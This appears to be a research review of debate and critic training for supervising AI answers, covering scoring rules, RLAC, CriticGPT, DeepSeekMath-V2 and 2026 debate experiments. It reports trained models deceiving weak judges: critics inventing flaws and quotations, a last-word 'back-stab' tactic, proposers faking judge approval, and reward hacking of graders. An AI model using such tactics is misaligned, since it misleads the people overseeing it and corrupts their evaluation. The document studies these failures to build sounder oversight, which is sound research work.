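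Vojtech Kovarik had also described debate as a way of protecting a judge from hidden flaws, but he concluded that the rewards must be zero-sum. In his argument, which Demski quotes in full, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Whether a debater should speak depends on how the debate is scored when the judge is confused. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and a debater who stays silent has an even chance of winning, so the expected score is 0. If the debater speaks, the judge is confused 10% of the time, and otherwise the debater wins with probability 0.55. If confusion counts as a draw worth 0, the expected score from speaking is 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09, so the debater should speak. If both players lose when the judge is confused, the expected score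 is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so the debater should stay silent, even about a fatal flaw.

Kovarik generalised from this example that once the players' total reward can vary, each has to weigh exposing the other's flaws against keeping the total high. He suggested testing any proposed rule change by imagining that the debaters are greedy and extremely clever people.

Demski answered that the example is mainly an argument against penalising both players for an unclear debate, which his rule doesn't do. But he accepted that the general worry applies to his game away from the honest equilibrium. The third case in the table above illustrates this. The error is real and the critic has a 50% chance of explaining it, but a 30% risk of a convincing false reply is enough to keep it from objecting. The critic would have objected under a constant-sum reward.

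A commenter on Demski's post raised a related concern, that debaters in a non-zero-sum game might collude. Demski thought this treated training too much like a deal between people. If training rewards each move only for its immediate payoff, the players in a prisoner's dilemma will learn to betray each other, even though both would gain by cooperating. This is a fair answer to the worry about collusion, but not to Kovarik's example, in which the debater keeps quiet because speaking has a lower expected score, not because of an agreement with anyone.

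Kenton and colleagues take a position close to Kovarik's. They write that debate gives an accurate signal, even in theory, only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. They hope to start with models that don't yet collude and to train them in a way that gives them no reason to begin.

### What Demski conceded to Shah

Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the paper on the DeepMind experiment, questioned in the comments whether the new scoring rule was needed. If every dishonest argument has a refutation that the judge accepts, an honest proposer in a zero-sum debate can always answer a false objection. If some honest arguments also have no convincing false refutation, the proposer will eventually reach such an argument and win if the debate is long enough. The critic may do whatever gives it a chance of winning, but the supervisor can still use the proposer's answer.

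Demski replied that honesty is a very weak equilibrium for the critic. A critic facing a correct answer loses if it concedes, so it has nothing to lose by lying. If each convincing statement has a convincing reply, the winner may be whoever speaks last, which gives the liar an even chance instead of a certain loss. And if the proposer sometimes fails to find the right refutation, the critic will do better by lying than by conceding. Shah agreed that this could happen. He expected honesty to be a stronger equilibrium the more often honest arguments have no convincing false refutation.

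Shah and Demski were partly talking about different players. Shah's argument, much like the comparison with a defence attorney, protects the *proposer's* honesty and doesn't rely on the critic. Demski wanted a critic that concedes, and Shah's argument doesn't give the critic a reason to do so. Even if a full debate always leads the judge to the truth, the critic earns 0 whether it concedes or raises a false objection, which is the tie R₁ = R₀ from the constant-sum calculation. Any error by the judge or the proposer can break the tie in favour of objecting.

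Shah also argued that the −2 penalty could make matters worse. If the proposer opens with a lie, a critic that knows a true refutation might still concede, because the proposer could answer with another lie. In a zero-sum debate, the critic would at least have objected. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". Even when a true objection is certain to convince the judge (p = 1), the critic should make it only if the chance of a successful dishonest reply is below 50%, which Demski called a high bar.

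Shah's most general objection applies to every scoring rule that relies on the judge's reactions. If every argument, honest or not, has a refutation that convinces the judge, then honest and dishonest statements get the same response, and nothing that happens in the game lets the players tell them apart. Under any such rule, an equilibrium with honest players therefore has a counterpart in which they are at least sometimes dishonest, so honesty can't be the only equilibrium.

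Demski had argued that the penalty was needed because a dishonest player could otherwise argue forever. After the discussion, he added a note to the post saying that if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and debate has bigger problems than its scoring. Shah's solution was to assume that convincing lies are not always available, while Demski preferred to assume only that they are harder to find during training. Either assumption gives some reason to expect that a liar will run out of replies, in which case the penalty isn't needed to end the argument. Demski ends the note by admitting that he has given little reason to prefer a scoring rule that isn't zero-sum.

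The concession is about his argument for the rule, and it doesn't show that a zero-sum reward will teach a critic to concede. The calculation with p and q is still correct as arithmetic, but it gives no reason to think that a real judge and real debaters would have values of p and q for which the rule beats an ordinary zero-sum game. Choosing the scores can't settle that, because p and q depend on how easily the judge believes false statements and how well the proposer can refute them.

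There is little experimental evidence on rewarding critics for conceding. Kenton and colleagues mention that preliminary runs allowing draws did no better than training without a critic. Based on their debates with untrained critics, Elasky and colleagues recommend letting critics agree, letting judges find both sides unsupported, and training critics with rewards for checks that could prove a claim false rather than for disagreement in general. The last recommendation matters most for training, because a critic that is allowed to agree still has an incentive to object if objecting is rewarded more.

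*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* makes a separate argument for the same conclusion. If the rules let both players be honest, a supervisor with an independent way to detect lies can penalise every lie. In a zero-sum game that requires one player to defend a falsehood, the same penalty could stop that player from learning its role. Demski warned that this advantage is easily lost. A rule requiring the second player to offer a rival answer before conceding would force it to lie whenever the first answer was already the best one.

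## Checking an objection before rewarding it

Developers can make a critic name a specific fault, then test whether that fault exists and reward the critic only if it does, instead of rewarding it for being persuasive. The test can involve running a program on one input or looking up a factual claim. For a proof, a second model can check whether the disputed step fails, which is a much narrower question than whether the whole proof is right.

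### How RLAC tests an objection

In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic this way on short biographies and programs. Both tasks involve many requirements, since every fact in a biography must be true and a program must work on every permitted input. The critic tries to pick the requirement that the answer is most likely to fail.

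Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to task s passes check c, and 0 if it fails. A correct answer passes every check, so the lowest value of R over all checks must be 1. Training therefore looks for the proposer that does best against the most damaging critic:

max over proposers, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c).

This has the same structure as Irving and colleagues' two-move debate, except that a test result, R, replaces the judge's verdict, H.

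With biographies, a round of training goes like this:

1. The proposer writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic picks one sentence and states, in at most eight words, the false claim it contains.
3. An external validator checks that the claim really appears in that sentence, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the proposer gets 0. If it is true, the proposer gets 1 and the critic gets 0.
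5. Both models learn from pairs of outputs, by an algorithm that makes the better output in each pair more likely. The proposer's pairs match a biography that passed with one that failed. The critic's pairs match a confirmed objection with a rejected one.

The check on the sentence in step 3 prevents a critic from earning a reward for an error it made up. Without the check, a critic could falsely claim that a biography of Einstein gives New York as his birthplace, and it would earn a reward because Wikipedia shows that he was not born there.

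With programs, the critic supplies only an input. The validator runs a reference solution on that input to get the expected output, then runs the proposer's program and compares the outputs. In one task, a program had to resize a drawing canvas and fill the new area with empty pixels, but the proposer's program returned a blank canvas, which erased the drawing. Before training, the critic tested the program on an empty canvas, where there was nothing to erase. After training, it exposed the bug by enlarging a completely filled 2 × 2 canvas to 3 × 3.

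### What each player earns when nothing is wrong

If the answer is correct and the validator works, the proposer gets 1 and the critic gets 0, however well the critic words its objection. The rewards still add up to 1, as in the DeepMind experiment, but persuasion alone no longer reduces an honest proposer's reward.

This method doesn't train the critic to concede. Its instructions are to find exactly one error, and they don't cover the case where there is none. When a biography is correct, all four of the critic's proposals fail the test. That leaves no confirmed objection to pair with a rejected one, so the biography provides no training signal. Adding an option to concede would not change much by itself, because a concession would presumably also receive a reward of 0.

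The trained critic kept making false objections. Late in training, about 60% of the claims it disputed in biographies were found correct when checked. This would be a serious problem with a judge that readily believed false objections. With a reliable validator, a false objection wastes one lookup and the chance to catch a real error elsewhere in the biography, which matters because the proposer gets full reward for any error the critic fails to name.

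To make conceding strictly better, one could charge the critic for each objection that fails the test. Suppose a confirmed objection earns 1, a failed one costs k, and a concession earns 0. If the critic's objection has probability r of being true, it should object only when

r − k(1 − r) > 0, or r > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, the critic should object only if it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 0.25, more than 20%. At k = 1, a critic that expects to be right 40% of the time, about the average for the critic above, would therefore do better to say nothing. A larger k would reduce false objections but also leave more real errors unreported. Demski's scoring rule has a similar penalty, but it depends on whether a refutation convinces the judge. Wells and colleagues have also suggested penalising spurious critiques.

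Even without such a penalty, RLAC improved the proposer. In eight-sentence biographies written by the model Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7%, but it made about 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. On programming, the average score across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran a fixed set of tests. RLAC used 192,000 test runs, and the fixed-test method used 7.86 million.

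The biography result may be overstated, because the researchers measured it with the same fact-checking tool that supplied the rewards. If the proposer had learned to write false claims that the tool accepts, the score would also have gone up. The programming benchmarks have their own tests, so the gain on them is better evidence, but it is only 1.5 points.

Two further experiments with a smaller model tested whether the method needs the validator's judgments and the critic's training. When the researchers replaced the validator's answers with random ones, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% from before training. When they kept the validator but stopped training the critic, the share reached 82.5%, about as high as with the full method. But the proposer achieved this partly by stating fewer facts overall. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average,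 down from 19.6 before training, while under the full method the number rose to 21.6.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

Researchers knew critics could invent faults before anyone built a validator into the critic's reward. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. Their critic had to produce a criticism even if the summary was perfect, so they trained the same model to give two scores, one for whether a summary has any flaw and one for whether a given criticism is valid and helpful. A user could check the first score before asking for a criticism and the second before believing it.

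Human reviewers judged the model's summaries more harshly when they saw its criticisms. Reviewers without this help found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Those who saw the criticisms found something in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The criticisms may have revealed real flaws or led reviewers to see flaws that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell valid criticisms of poor answers from misleading criticisms of good ones.

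Researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with an AI critic's help and 27% without it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted reviewers'. So the critic helped people find more of the planted flaws without making them noticeably less accurate. But every summary in this test had a flaw, so the test can't show how the critic affects people's opinion of a summary without one.

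McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors for training as well. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT on these ratings. The contractors could easily tell whether a critique had caught the bug they knew about, but they had to judge for themselves whether its other complaints were real.

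The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the bug, and the more likely it was to include a bug that didn't exist or a trivial complaint. These are the two sides of a familiar trade. Recall is the share of real errors that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its claims that are true. McAleese and colleagues could move along this trade without retraining, by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

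predicted rating + m × number of passages criticised.

A larger m favours longer critiques, which include more real problems but also more invented ones. The team did not know which value of m would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each value.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques written by people alone.

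CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, which are closer to the case of an answer with nothing wrong. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who had read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of flawless-rated answers. The critic evidently found flaws that people had missed. But about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating, and some reviewers who lowered their ratings may have believed a false complaint. The two percentages are also not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

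Running the code shows whether a critic's objection is valid, so measuring precision doesn't have to depend on opinion. In the RLAC programming experiment, 42.3% of the untrained critic's test inputs initially exposed a real error. As the proposer trained against this fixed critic, the figure fell to 33.9%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer was learning to avoid the tests the critic usually chose. Part of the fall could also come from better programs, which have fewer errors to find. But the critic that kept training stayed above 39%, even though its proposer ended up slightly better, so their explanation probably accounts for some of the fall.

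### Checking the flaws reported in a proof

Nobody can run an ordinary written proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for such proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then trained a second model to check its criticisms. They call the critic a verifier. It reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a grade: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had graded a sample of proofs on the same scale. If the mathematicians' grade was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier initially earned

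1 − |s′ − s|,

provided its report had the right format.

This formula doesn't use the list of problems. Suppose a proof breaks down at step 7, and the mathematicians gave it 0. A verifier that accepts step 7, invents an error in step 3 and also gives 0 earns the full reward, the same as a verifier that found the real gap.

The loophole applies mainly to flawed proofs. On a correct proof, a verifier earns 1 if it finds no problem and gives a score of 1, and nothing if it invents a fatal error and gives 0, so the mathematicians' grades already rewarded conceding. But a verifier that learns to invent errors in proofs that look weak may also invent them in a correct proof that merely looks unusual, and a proposer can't improve its proof by trying to fix imaginary errors.

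To close the loophole, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's reports on whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the verifier's grade. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted score. The report with the invented error in step 3 would now earn 1 × 0 = 0 if the meta-verifier identified the error as invented.

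With this change, the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and its grades remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier itself assigned those quality scores. Training a model to score well with a grader usually raises that grader's scores, whether or not the work has improved, so the increase is weaker evidence than new ratings from mathematicians would have been.

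Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to reward a model for writing proofs. This proposer also had to assess its own work. The proof counted for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. The proposer gets 1 for a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment. If the proof is fatally flawed, it gets 0.24 for admitting the real flaw and scoring the proof 0, but nothing if it claims the proof is complete.

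For the hardest competition problems, the team generated many proofs and had the model check each one 64 times. The problems that human experts later marked as fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 checks, which suggests that the model rarely invented flaws in those proofs. If it had invented a flaw in 5% of its checks, independently each time, a correct proof would have passed all 64 only about 4% of the time. But the search went through many candidates and favoured those with high scores, so the selected proofs may have been unusually easy for the model to accept. The model could have invented flaws more often in other correct proofs.

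### Rewarding a critic for what happens next

Another way to test a criticism is to have the proposer revise its answer in response, and reward the critic if the new answer is right. Xi, Huang and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with known answers in *Critique-RL* (2026). They found that the critics learned to give more useful advice but did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

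The experiments compared three versions of the reward. The first gave 1 whenever the revised answer was right. The second rewarded the change in correctness, giving 1 for fixing a wrong answer and −1 for spoiling a right one. Both made critics too conservative. They rarely spoiled right answers, but they left too many wrong ones uncorrected. The third version gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, which made critics too aggressive. They fixed more wrong answers but continued to persuade the proposer to abandon right ones.

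The first two versions had similar effects because they rank the possible critiques of any given answer in the same order. They differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critic can't influence.

An invented example shows why the third version encourages objections. Suppose that after an objection, the proposer fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 50% of right ones, and that without an objection it leaves the answer alone. Let w be the critic's estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Under the first version, objecting raises the critic's expected reward if 0.3w > 0.5(1 − w), so w must exceed 62.5%. Under the third, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2, so the condition becomes 0.3w > 0.1(1 − w), and the critic should object whenever w exceeds 25%.

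None of these rewards depends on what the critic said about the original answer. If the critic falsely objects to a right answer and the proposer ignores the objection, the critic still gets the full reward under the first version. Xi and colleagues found that, under each of the three rewards, critics got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

The solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict on the original answer was correct, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

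On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small model solved 36.9% without a critic and 46.1% with the best critic trained only on revisions. That critic's verdicts were right 69.3% of the time. Two-stage training raised the solve rate to 48.6% and the share of correct verdicts to 82.8%. Without the second stage's reward for correct verdicts and its drift penalty, the share of correct verdicts fell to 77.7%. The main results don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false objections.

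A critic can also reach the correct verdict with an unsound criticism. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to imitate a stronger model's critiques, using only critiques that reached the right verdict. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% for the untrained model. Yet the proposer's success rate after revision was only 15.0%, compared with 14.4% before. The critic often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, like the DeepSeek verifier that grades a proof correctly for a made-up reason.

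Tang and colleagues therefore rewarded both the verdict and the revision, but rewarded a successful revision only if the original answer was wrong and the critic had said so. An objection to a right answer is never rewarded under this rule, even if the answer is still right after revision. With this training, the success rate after revision reached 21.2%.

The schemes treat a critic facing a correct answer very differently. The table shows what it earns if all labels and checks are accurate:

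| Reward | Concession | False objection |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-sum, based on the judge's votes | Share of votes that reject the answer anyway | Share of votes that reject the answer after the objection |
| RLAC | Not available | 0 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, with the second check | 1 | At most 0.5 if it lowers the grade |
| Correctness of the revision alone | 1 if the answer stays right | 1 if the answer stays right |
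| *Critique-RL*, first stage | 1 | 0 |
| *RefCritic* | 1 | 0 |

The schemes that give a reward of 1 for a concession and less for a false objection all use known answers or expert grades to establish when the answer is correct and the critic should be rewarded for agreeing. A validator that only tests objections can't establish this, because a failed objection doesn't show that the answer has no other fault.

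### When the check is itself a judgment

A critic trained on problems with an answer key might also help on questions without one. The two-stage critics helped on mathematics problems they had not trained on. With the larger of two models, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on one set of these problems, but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on a harder set. These problems still had known answers, so the results provide little evidence about how the critics would do on research proofs or long-term plans.

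The other hope is that checking an objection is easier than judging the whole answer. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This is plausible, and it is why the critic should name a specific fault. But a checker that is itself a model can make mistakes, and training will then reward the critic for false objections that the checker accepts. On a correct answer, a false objection still increases the critic's expected reward only when R₁ > R₀, but R₁ is now the probability that the checker wrongly confirms the objection.

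A checker with a low average error rate can still confirm false objections often, because the critic chooses which objection to make. Suppose a checker wrongly confirms only 2% of false objections, and a critic can generate 50 different ones for the same correct answer. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that the checker will confirm at least one of them. Training can then teach the critic which kinds of false objection the checker confirms. When RLAC trains its critic, a correct answer yields a training pair only if the validator confirms some objection to it, so everything the critic learns from correct answers comes from the validator's mistakes.

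Even a test that runs code depends on judgments. In the RLAC programming experiment, a language model wrote the reference solutions, and the team kept those that passed existing tests, which contained errors. If a reference solution is wrong on some unusual input, a critic that finds the input gets a reward, and the proposer loses one for a correct program. The validator also accepts any input on which the reference solution runs properly. If a task specifies that n is at least 1 and a critic tests n = 0, two correct programs may give different outputs, and the validator would count the difference as a bug. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with reference solutions from GPT-4o and got almost the same average score, 56.5 instead of 56.6. This makes it unlikely that the gain came from quirks shared by the proposer and the reference solutions, but it doesn't rule out mistakes common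 to both sets of references.

A checker's mistakes can also feed back into its own training. In the last two rounds of work on DeepSeekMath-V2, the verifier and meta-verifier labelled new proofs without human help. If repeated checks produced no confirmed flaw, the proof received a grade of 1. The team reports that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but a flaw that the verifier misses every time would enter the training data in a proof labelled correct. The team also trained one model both to report flaws and to check those reports, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

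A critic rewarded only for finding failing cases also has no reason to point out an unsupported assumption. If the supervisor rewards such objections too, the checker has to judge whether the assumption needed support, and a persuasive critic can again influence the result.

A developer can measure how often a trained critic gets false objections past the checker by running the critic on a held-out set of answers that experts have confirmed as correct. Each objection the checker confirms there is either a real error that the experts missed or a false objection that would have earned a reward. Testing an untrained critic instead would probably give too low a figure, because that critic has not yet had a chance to learn which false objections the checker accepts.

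## What trained critics did to correct answers

The false objections a critic learns depend on the mistakes of the judge that rewards it, so finding out what it learns requires training one. In 2026, two teams, Wells and colleagues and a group at Google DeepMind, each trained critics on the verdicts of a language-model judge, without checking whether the objections were true. Both teams' critics learned to attack correct solutions. The judge used by Wells and colleagues believed these attacks more and more often. Google DeepMind's judge was misled much less often, but only after the team had limited how much the critics could write.

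Earlier training experiments could not have shown this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the debaters argued about stories, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. The experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so a debater that attacked the right answer was following its instructions. The 2026 critics could agree with a solution, although agreeing usually lowered their reward.

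### A complaint that fits any solution

Wells and colleagues took problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems that *Critique-RL* also used. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion. In separate runs, the same Qwen model was also the judge.

In the shorter of two debate formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, and the judge decided. The longer format added a reply from the proposer and then a second speech from the critic. For comparison, the team trained proposers through consultancy and with rewards based on the true answers. Each training step covered 64 problems, with eight debates on each.

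Proposers became more accurate on held-out problems in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats fell between consultancy and training on true answers in accuracy, as the team had hoped. With the Qwen judge, all four methods did about equally well, because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

The judges' verdicts, however, got worse. In the longer format with the Llama judge, the share of right verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, or about 25,600 debates, mostly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also began to reject more of them, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. Its near-perfect early results came against an untrained critic and didn't show how well it would handle a trained one. Proposers kept improving anyway, which is possible as long as the judge rejects correct solutions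 less often than wrong ones.

The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, saying, for example, that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". A critic can say this about any solution without understanding the problem, so if the complaint persuades a judge once, it will probably work again on other problems. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind saw something similar when they trained proposers without a critic. Tricks that impressed the judge carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does.

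The complaint about incomplete proofs can be true even when the answer is correct, because the researchers scored only the final answer. Some false rejections may have happened because the judge applied a stricter standard than the researchers did. But this can't explain why rejections became more common during training, since neither the judge nor its instructions changed.

In the longer format, the critic also learned a trick that the researchers call a back-stab. It agreed in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It then declared the solution incorrect in its second speech, and the judge gave its verdict before the proposer could reply.

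### The last word

Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules for this behaviour. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, and nothing rewards it for honesty. It also speaks last in both formats.

Giving the critic the last word would be a problem even under Demski's scoring rule, which gives an objection an expected score of p − 2q. If the critic is certain to have the last word, the proposer can't refute the objection, so q is zero and any objection with some chance of convincing the judge is worth making.

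Wells and colleagues suggest giving the critic a large penalty if the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. The proposer would need a turn after the critic's final speech, which neither format allows. And if the same weak judge has to decide whether the critique was spurious, a proposer with a wrong solution might get the critic penalised for a valid objection.

They also suggest that both sides could write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic can't adapt its last attack to the proposer's last defence. This might not stop the back-stab, because the critic could still agree at first and then attack in its final statement, which the proposer wouldn't see before writing its own. A rule against raising new objections in a final statement would address the back-stab more directly.

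The researchers don't know whether such patches will lead to robust rules or whether each one will just expose a subtler trick. They also wonder whether changing the judge's three possible verdicts would have helped. The debaters' prompts already included a note about seeking the truth, but they haven't tested whether the note made a difference.

### Debate on harder problems

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems that the debaters could not yet solve reliably. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team chose a weaker judge because developers may one day use an older model to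 supervise the training of its successor.

The proposer received r, the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured it, and the critic received 1 − r. The judge was told to consider only whether the final answer was correct and to ignore persuasive language. It was also warned that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to deceive this judge. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next and counted 128 orders, but the correct total is 704. A critic could have refuted this assumption with the case where the secretary types letter 7 after lunch, before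 letter 9 arrives. After its calculation, the proposer added imaginary remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called the solution an easy win. The real judge accepted the solution.

By the time training was 30% complete, such impersonations appeared about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained with a critic did not develop the same habits, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

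The highest accuracies on held-out problems were:

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.30% | 1 |

The researchers treat training on true answers as an approximate ceiling. Without a critic, the proposer falls 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 percentage points short of it. Adding a critic gains 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points. The share of the gap that debate recovers is therefore

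2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45,

which is the 45% that the paper reports.

This percentage is less certain than the accuracies because it is one small difference divided by another. The ceiling comes from a single run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. If that were the true ceiling, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If instead the accuracy with debate were at the lower end of its own interval, 73.69%, the share would be 23%. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

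Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak, when accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its highest level with one. A developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is more useful than two extra points at the peak. Debate took longer to reach its peak because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

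### When the critic stopped conceding

In the DeepMind training, the critic often conceded early on but rarely did so late in training. By then it had learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about wording as described earlier.

The default prompt had instructed the critic to behave differently. It described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, told it to confirm correct solutions, and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. Another version of the prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic found no error, it was to point the judge to the part that most needed checking and not call the solution correct. Critics trained under either prompt developed the same habits.

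Training worked against an instruction to concede, but it doesn't override every instruction. In another experiment, the team told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones. Training did not stop the critic from fabricating arithmetic errors when the judge was weakened, and the judge often believed them. Both results probably occurred because the reward encouraged the critic to invent flaws in correct solutions.

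One debate from late in training shows what an unsuccessful false objection looked like. The task was to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. Writing y for log₂ x turns the terms into y, 1 + y/2 and (2 + y)/3. In a geometric sequence, the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two, which gives

y² − 4y − 12 = 0.

So y is 6 or −2, and x is 64 or 1/4. The proposer found both values of x and also considered x = 1, where the terms are 0, 1 and 2/3. These can't form a geometric sequence because no multiple of 0 is 1.

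The critic claimed to have found the "single, outcome-changing error". The proposer had said that its equation applied only if the first term wasn't 0, but had then used the equation to reject x = 1. The wording was a little inconsistent, but x = 1 is not a solution, so this didn't affect the answer. The judge worked through the algebra, checked both values and accepted the answer.

The critic didn't raise a better objection that was available. For x = 1/4 the terms are −2, 0 and 0, and some textbooks don't count a sequence containing zeros as geometric. This objection would have concerned the answer itself, and might have won votes even though the dataset counts the answer as correct.

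In another debate, the critic used almost the same opening words for a valid objection. The proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers, and answered about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that no three positive numbers satisfying the conditions could produce the proposer's value, and the judge confirmed this and rejected the solution. The phrase about an outcome-changing error comes from the critic's prompt, so the judge could not use it to tell whether an objection was valid.

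Elasky and colleagues found that debate between untrained models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to check rather than as testimony to summarise. If a critic objects to nearly everything, the judge can't tell from its objections which solutions the critic thinks are wrong, even if the critic could have classified them well. The judge then has to rely on checking what the critic says about each solution.

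### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when a judge can't check much for itself by preventing the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it emphasised these claims with bold type and capital letters. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

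Anyone can expose an invented quotation by rereading the solution, and the proposer has a strong reason to do so, so the team let the proposer write a rebuttal after the critique. With the weakened judge, this format gave the highest accuracy, followed by debate without a rebuttal and then by training without a critic. The formats ranked in the same order for how reliable the judge's verdicts were. With the rebuttal, accuracy almost reached the level achieved with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference, probably because that judge already performed well enough without one.

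In one of these debates, the proposer correctly found that x = 256/81 and y = 64/27 satisfy y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. The critic urged the judge to examine how the proposer had calculated a derivative, but didn't allege a particular error. The derivative was correct, and the answer didn't depend on it, since the proposer had also solved the equations directly. In its rebuttal, the proposer defended the calculation and called the critique baseless. The weakened judge confirmed the answer and dismissed the critique in four sentences.

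The rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution, so training also reinforces rebuttals that persuade the judge. Proposers learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. They have the same reason to write this way whether their solution is correct or wrong. The judge still began to focus more on the mathematics, and the researchers call the result only a tentative point in favour of extra turns.

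Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Gould and colleagues found that a rebuttal made the proposer more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs in Lean. They selected among many sampled outputs instead of training the models.

### Why the critic had to be brief

In the preliminary DeepMind runs, critics could write as much as they liked. Their critiques grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The team reports in a blog post that accuracy then collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to going second, since it can read the solution and choose its best attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that withstands any attack the critic might choose.

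The team responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that increased the further a critique went over the limit. They also limited rebuttals, but not solutions. The critic could still reason privately at any length, so the limit restricted only what the judge saw. All three limits produced similar training dynamics and peak accuracies. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

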